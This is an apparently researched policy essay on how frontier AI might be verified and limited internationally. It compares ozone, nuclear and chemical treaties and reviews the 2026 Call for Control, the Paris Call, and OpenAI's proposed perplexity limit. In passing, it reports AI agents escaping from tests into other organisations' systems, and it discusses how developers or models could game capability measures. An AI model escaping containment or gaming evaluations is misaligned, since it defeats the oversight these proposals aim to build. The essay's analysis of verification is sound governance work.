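The chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol were easy to count, and a few large companies made most of them. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Members also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so staying out cost money, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Most importantly, companies could sell substitutes, because people who bought refrigerators did not care which gas was inside.

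Scientists detected cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Further measurements traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

A limit on training compute would follow the same approach, counting what goes into a model without inspecting the laboratory. But a secret training run releases nothing that a station on another continent could measure except heat, which any large data centre gives off. A more capable model also has no substitute yet, so a company that gives one up loses its product, whereas DuPont only had to change an ingredient.

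### Inspectors who stay

A domestic regulator can also see inside a private company by stationing inspectors there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes. The plant's owner must give them an office and much the same access as its own employees. The commission limits how long they stay at one site so that they do not grow too close to the staff. The owner cannot make them leave, whereas METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic only as long as the company allows.

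Resident inspectors can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The damage had developed over several years while inspectors were on site. There had been signs, such as clogged air filters, but neither the company nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had connected them.

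The United States stations resident inspectors at more than fifty nuclear power stations. Placing ten at each of the five largest American AI developers would take only fifty people, though finding fifty with the right skills could be hard. Secrecy is a bigger difference between the two industries, because a power company loses little if a competitor learns how it runs a reactor, while an inspector at an AI developer would see methods worth billions. Resident inspectors also report to their own government, so other countries would still have to trust what that government told them.

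### How frontier AI compares

Four conditions help explain these results: something physical to count, few producers, a fear that rivals share, and a cost for refusing inspection.

| | Something to count | Few producers | Shared fear | Cost of refusing inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Strong: uranium and plutonium | Strong: few enrichment plants | Strong | Mixed: sanctions, sometimes force | Good at declared sites; several hidden programmes |
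| Chemical | Partial: listed chemicals | Weak: thousands of sites | Strong in most countries | Weak in practice | Declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria kept using weapons |
| Biological | Weak: organisms grow from a tiny sample | Weak: many laboratories | Mixed | None: no inspections to refuse | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Ozone | Strong: tonnes made and traded | Strong | Strong | No inspections, but non-members lost trade | Nearly complete phase-out |
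| Frontier AI | Partial: chips, but not weights or ideas | Strong for now | Partial | None internationally | No treaty yet |

Four treaties are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because the ozone treaty had all the advantages, including substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. Still, the biological weapons treaty shows the danger of relying on fear alone. Nearly everyone dreaded these weapons, but the Soviet Union violated the treaty, and some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

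Frontier AI does best on the number of producers, though this could change quickly if training gets cheaper.

Shared fear is harder to judge. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rival powers cooperated deeply and fairly fast. AI has had no comparable shock. Many developers say AI worries them, but they and their governments also fear losing to a rival, and so far that second fear has influenced their actions more.

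The penalty for refusing is the weakest point, and also the one governments could most easily change. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could follow nuclear practice and treat a refusal as a breach in itself and as a sign that the country is hiding something worse. The other members could then stop selling it chips. That would hurt a country that imports all its chips, but it would hurt China less each year as its own production grows.

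### Do these comparisons mislead?

Critics of the nuclear comparison make a good argument that theft of model weights is harder to detect than theft of uranium. Uranium is heavy and scarce, and if a thief takes a kilogram, the owner has a kilogram less. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector checking the stock would find nothing missing. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than earlier weapons programmes because its only notable physical trace is chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them.

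The usual reply is that the largest AI projects can be detected through the chips they use. Nuclear inspectors find enrichment plants easier to track than the uranium they produce, because the plants are large and hard to move. The IAEA has lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium, which would fit in a few cars. Similarly, a trained frontier model fits on a few disks, but training it takes a large data centre for weeks or months.

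The reply holds only until training ends. After that, a model is more like a germ than like uranium, because a thief who steals one copy can make as many more as they want. Running thousands of copies still takes a lot of chips, so inspectors could notice heavy use, but a small group with one copy would be very hard to find. Limits on chips therefore have to take effect before a dangerous model exists. Once it exists, the most useful protection is preventing theft of its weights.

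Electricity and chemicals are valuable to civilians, yet the companies that produce them accept inspection. This weakens another argument critics make, that AI is too valuable to civilians for governments to control it as they control weapons. The main difficulty is telling harmless products from dangerous ones. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons usually need about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. No instrument can take a comparable measurement of an AI model, and the same model may design both medicines and poisons.

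The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can ban more than its inspectors routinely check. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, including those not yet invented, but routine inspections cover only plants that handle chemicals on agreed lists or are otherwise likely to matter. An AI treaty could similarly ban a harmful use of any model but send inspectors only to developers of models above a compute threshold. The ban would still apply to smaller models, but inspectors would not check them.

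## What have governments agreed to, and who has stayed out?

Governments have signed several joint statements on frontier AI, but none limits what a company may build. The two most recent came in autumn 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems.

### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland led the first. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September with signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They made three demands:

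1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

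The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Another country had joined by the next day, and Bello counted 29 by late October. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and China, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, stayed out. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing at first, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

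The third demand is the most ambitious, but it only commits governments to "explore" an institution. The first demand might not cover internal deployment, because the leaders asked for tests before "deployment" without defining the word, and a company could take it to mean release to customers.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

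Companies signed this text too. The Canadian list has ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The Dutch list has the same companies, except that Japan's Sakana AI is missing. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to maintain the ability to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That wording covers internal models, which most disclosure laws cover only weakly.

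Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but nobody outside the company is responsible for deciding when that is. The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline or penalty and appointed no inspector. If OpenAI or Anthropic had no working way to shut down an internal model, the other signatories would probably learn of it only from the company, an employee or an accident.

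The official texts also differ on one important word, "verification". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version leaves out verification, possibly only because it is an earlier draft. None of the versions describes how verification would work.

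*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, objected that the Paris Call has no shared risk limits. The objection is sound, because the signatories agreed to measure dangerous abilities in comparable ways but not on any result that would oblige a company to stop.

The table compares these two texts with the statement that came out of an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025.

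| | Paris statement, February 2025 | Call for Control, by 22 September 2026 | Paris Call, by 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, through the Commission | No |

On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), a summary of a Politico report by the Belarusian outlet Хартия'97. Britain wants to take international norms for AI to the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so they would at least take part in the discussions there.

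### What the UN can ask for

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write assessments that synthesise existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. Both deal only with non-military uses of AI.

Neither can require a company to answer a question. The panel can use published research and whatever companies choose to share, but it has no special right to information about unreleased models. Even so, the United States opposed the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

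The Security Council has stronger powers because it can bind every UN member, and it once ordered Iraq to open its weapons programmes to inspectors. It met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, part of a sequence that Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, describes as unprecedented. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not impose inspections on OpenAI or DeepSeek against the wishes of their governments.

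### Washington and Beijing

American officials have opposed a strong international role in governing AI since President Trump returned to office. At the Paris summit of February 2025, they objected to mentions of existential risk, environmental language and a role for the UN, according to EPC's *The Paris Summit*. China and 57 others signed the final statement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but the United States did not. At the Seoul summit nine months earlier, the United States had signed the ministerial statement but China had not.

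In November 2026 Trump left room for some limits on AI. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the discussions on the Paris Call without signing it.

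Governments do not even agree on what to call the technology. Washington has pressed its partners to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Bello notes that the October chair's statement from the International Monetary Fund's steering committee referred instead to "advanced intelligence technologies". Finance officials will have trouble agreeing on the point at which the technology becomes dangerous if they cannot agree on its name.

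In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for equal rights to develop AI and criticised "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Neither proposal included inspections of companies. China also objects to the chip controls that would give the United States its main leverage over a violator, so any bargain between the two countries would probably have to cover those controls.

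The United States and China have talked directly, but about narrower subjects. Their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incident alerts the two sides were exploring in September 2026 would be another modest step and would not limit what either country's companies could train.

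Li (2026) reported in July, in *AI's new gatekeepers*, that the United States and China were tightening control over frontier models, including when companies release them and who may use them. Both governments therefore resist foreign control of their companies more than government control itself.

### Thresholds that companies define and redraw

If the institution in the Call for Control had existed in April 2026, with a duty to convene governments whenever a model crossed its developer's threshold for biological weapons, it would have had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.7 counted. Anthropic accepted that month that the new model met the wording of its threshold, but judged that it did not reach the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. The company rewrote the wording in May.

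It is unclear whether the institution should have called a meeting. Under the published wording it should have, but under Anthropic's interpretation it should not have, and a few weeks later the question would no longer have arisen. Governments would have had no agreed way to choose between the two readings, and Anthropic held most of the evidence.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Anyone who writes a threshold in advance has to guess how a model near it will behave, and a threshold that a fairly harmless model can cross needs correcting. An international agreement would also need a procedure for correcting its thresholds. But Anthropic was judging its own model, and a stricter reading could have cost it money. Bello reports CeSIA's conclusion that a minimum safety standard doesn't work as a minimum if each lab can change it on its own.

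The EU's code of practice tells developers to set risk tiers based on what models can do, but lets each developer choose its own. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and stop at different points.

Even with agreed wording, capabilities would be hard to measure. OpenAI calls its evaluation results "a lower bound" because testers may not bring out everything a model can do. A model's capabilities may therefore exceed a threshold even if its score does not. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, just beyond the range in which METR trusts its measurements.

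At Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without adequate precautions. The Paris statement of February 2025 did not build on that promise, according to Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft shortly before the summit. CFG, a European think tank, had urged the governments attending to take the first steps towards standard international thresholds.

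### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a technical proposal for a number that all developers could use. On 30 November Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, used an OpenAI essay to call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as developers gained confidence in their safety methods, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

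Pachocki's measure comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in the test text, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

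GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on a private collection of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% and would be about 50% at the losses Pachocki mentions.

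Developers would promise not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

The measure has two advantages for a regulator. A developer can calculate it during pre-training, before staff use the model, so a limit could apply even to a model that the company never releases. It also comes from a raw model that has not yet learned to act as an assistant or agent, so evaluation awareness should distort it less. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing its figures even though they help competitors judge its progress, and called the measure a good candidate to be one of several measures used.

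Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Developers could also game it, and those who reached the limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

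Two OpenAI models illustrate the first objection. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The difference in scores came from later training, and a limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between the two models.

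A limit could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, advances that now take a year would take nearly two. The plausible range is 35% to 75%, so those advances could take anywhere from sixteen months to almost three years. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to these companies, because if they could no longer improve pre-training, they would work harder on everything else. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Those other measurements could cover later training, but nobody has yet specified them.

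### Who could check the number

At present, nobody outside the companies could verify their loss figures. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.75 at one is not comparable to 0.75 at the other. Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier or government overseer.

The companies also divide text differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 700. If the first company splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If the second splits it into 1,250, its loss is 0.56 per token, and it appears to be far past a limit of 0.70 although its model is no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the test texts would still differ.

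An independent body could write one test text, keep it secret so that no company could train on it, and run every developer's raw model on it. The test would be cheap to run. But companies rarely give outsiders access to raw models, and the evaluators would need the probabilities behind the answers, not just the answers.

METR's staff inside Anthropic could plausibly do this soon. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor key figures such as its compute use. American officials could ask for the same test in their voluntary reviews. Neither arrangement would satisfy China, which would need its own inspectors or a method of testing models in a guarded room that both sides trusted.

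Even an honest test covers only the model the company presents. A developer could hand over an older version, or stop pre-training at 0.71 and continue much the same work under another name. Inspectors would have to compare the score with records of how much compute the company used and when. The score would be useful as one check among several, but it could not replace access to the company.

### Which has to come first?

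The Call for Control gives some support to Bello's view that visibility has to come before collective action. Its signatories want an institution to act on thresholds, but they could not yet say which companies had crossed one. Any limit they chose now might catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

The opposite view is that governments gain the power to demand information by agreeing to regulate. According to the call for international "red lines" that CeSIA (2025) announced in September 2025, only an international agreement could ensure that companies develop AI safely. Earlier regimes support this view. Nuclear inspectors could enter reactors because governments had signed agreements allowing it, and they gained wider access only after the case of Iraq exposed gaps in inspections. The EU passed the AI Act before its officials could see what any developer was building, then used the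 Act to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The two views conflict less if agreements about access are separated from agreements about limits. Governments can agree to a right to inspect, a common test or a shared incident form even if they know very little about current models. They need much better information before they can sensibly agree that development should stop at a loss of 0.70. But if they start with access, it may become a substitute for a limit, which is CeSIA's complaint about the Paris Call.

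A third view is that the most important governments stay out because of national interest, not because they cannot see what companies are building. EPC blamed the turn away from safety in 2025 on the race between the United States and China for dominance. The United States is the best evidence for this view. Its government can examine its companies' models in private, and so probably sees more than any other government, but it still opposes robust regulation. More disclosure by OpenAI or Anthropic would not obviously change its position.

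Britain's record also suggests that access to leading models does not determine whether a government signs international declarations on AI. Its AI Security Institute was testing these models both when Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 and when Britain signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

But visibility still matters when governments act in their national interest, because Trump's condition for guardrails was about China. An American president who could see that Chinese companies were keeping to the same limit would have less reason to fear falling behind. That would require information about DeepSeek and Alibaba, which an American disclosure law would not supply. If China offered credible inspections in return for the same access to American companies and Washington still refused, that would be strong evidence that American leaders valued their lead more than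 a limit.

Governments that have signed the Call for Control do not have to wait for that test. The EU and the other signatories could agree on a common threshold and require every developer that sells in their markets to let an independent body measure its models, including internal ones. American and Chinese companies would have to decide whether selling there was worth giving that access. This would be the first threshold that no company could change, though a developer could still refuse to be measured by giving up those markets.
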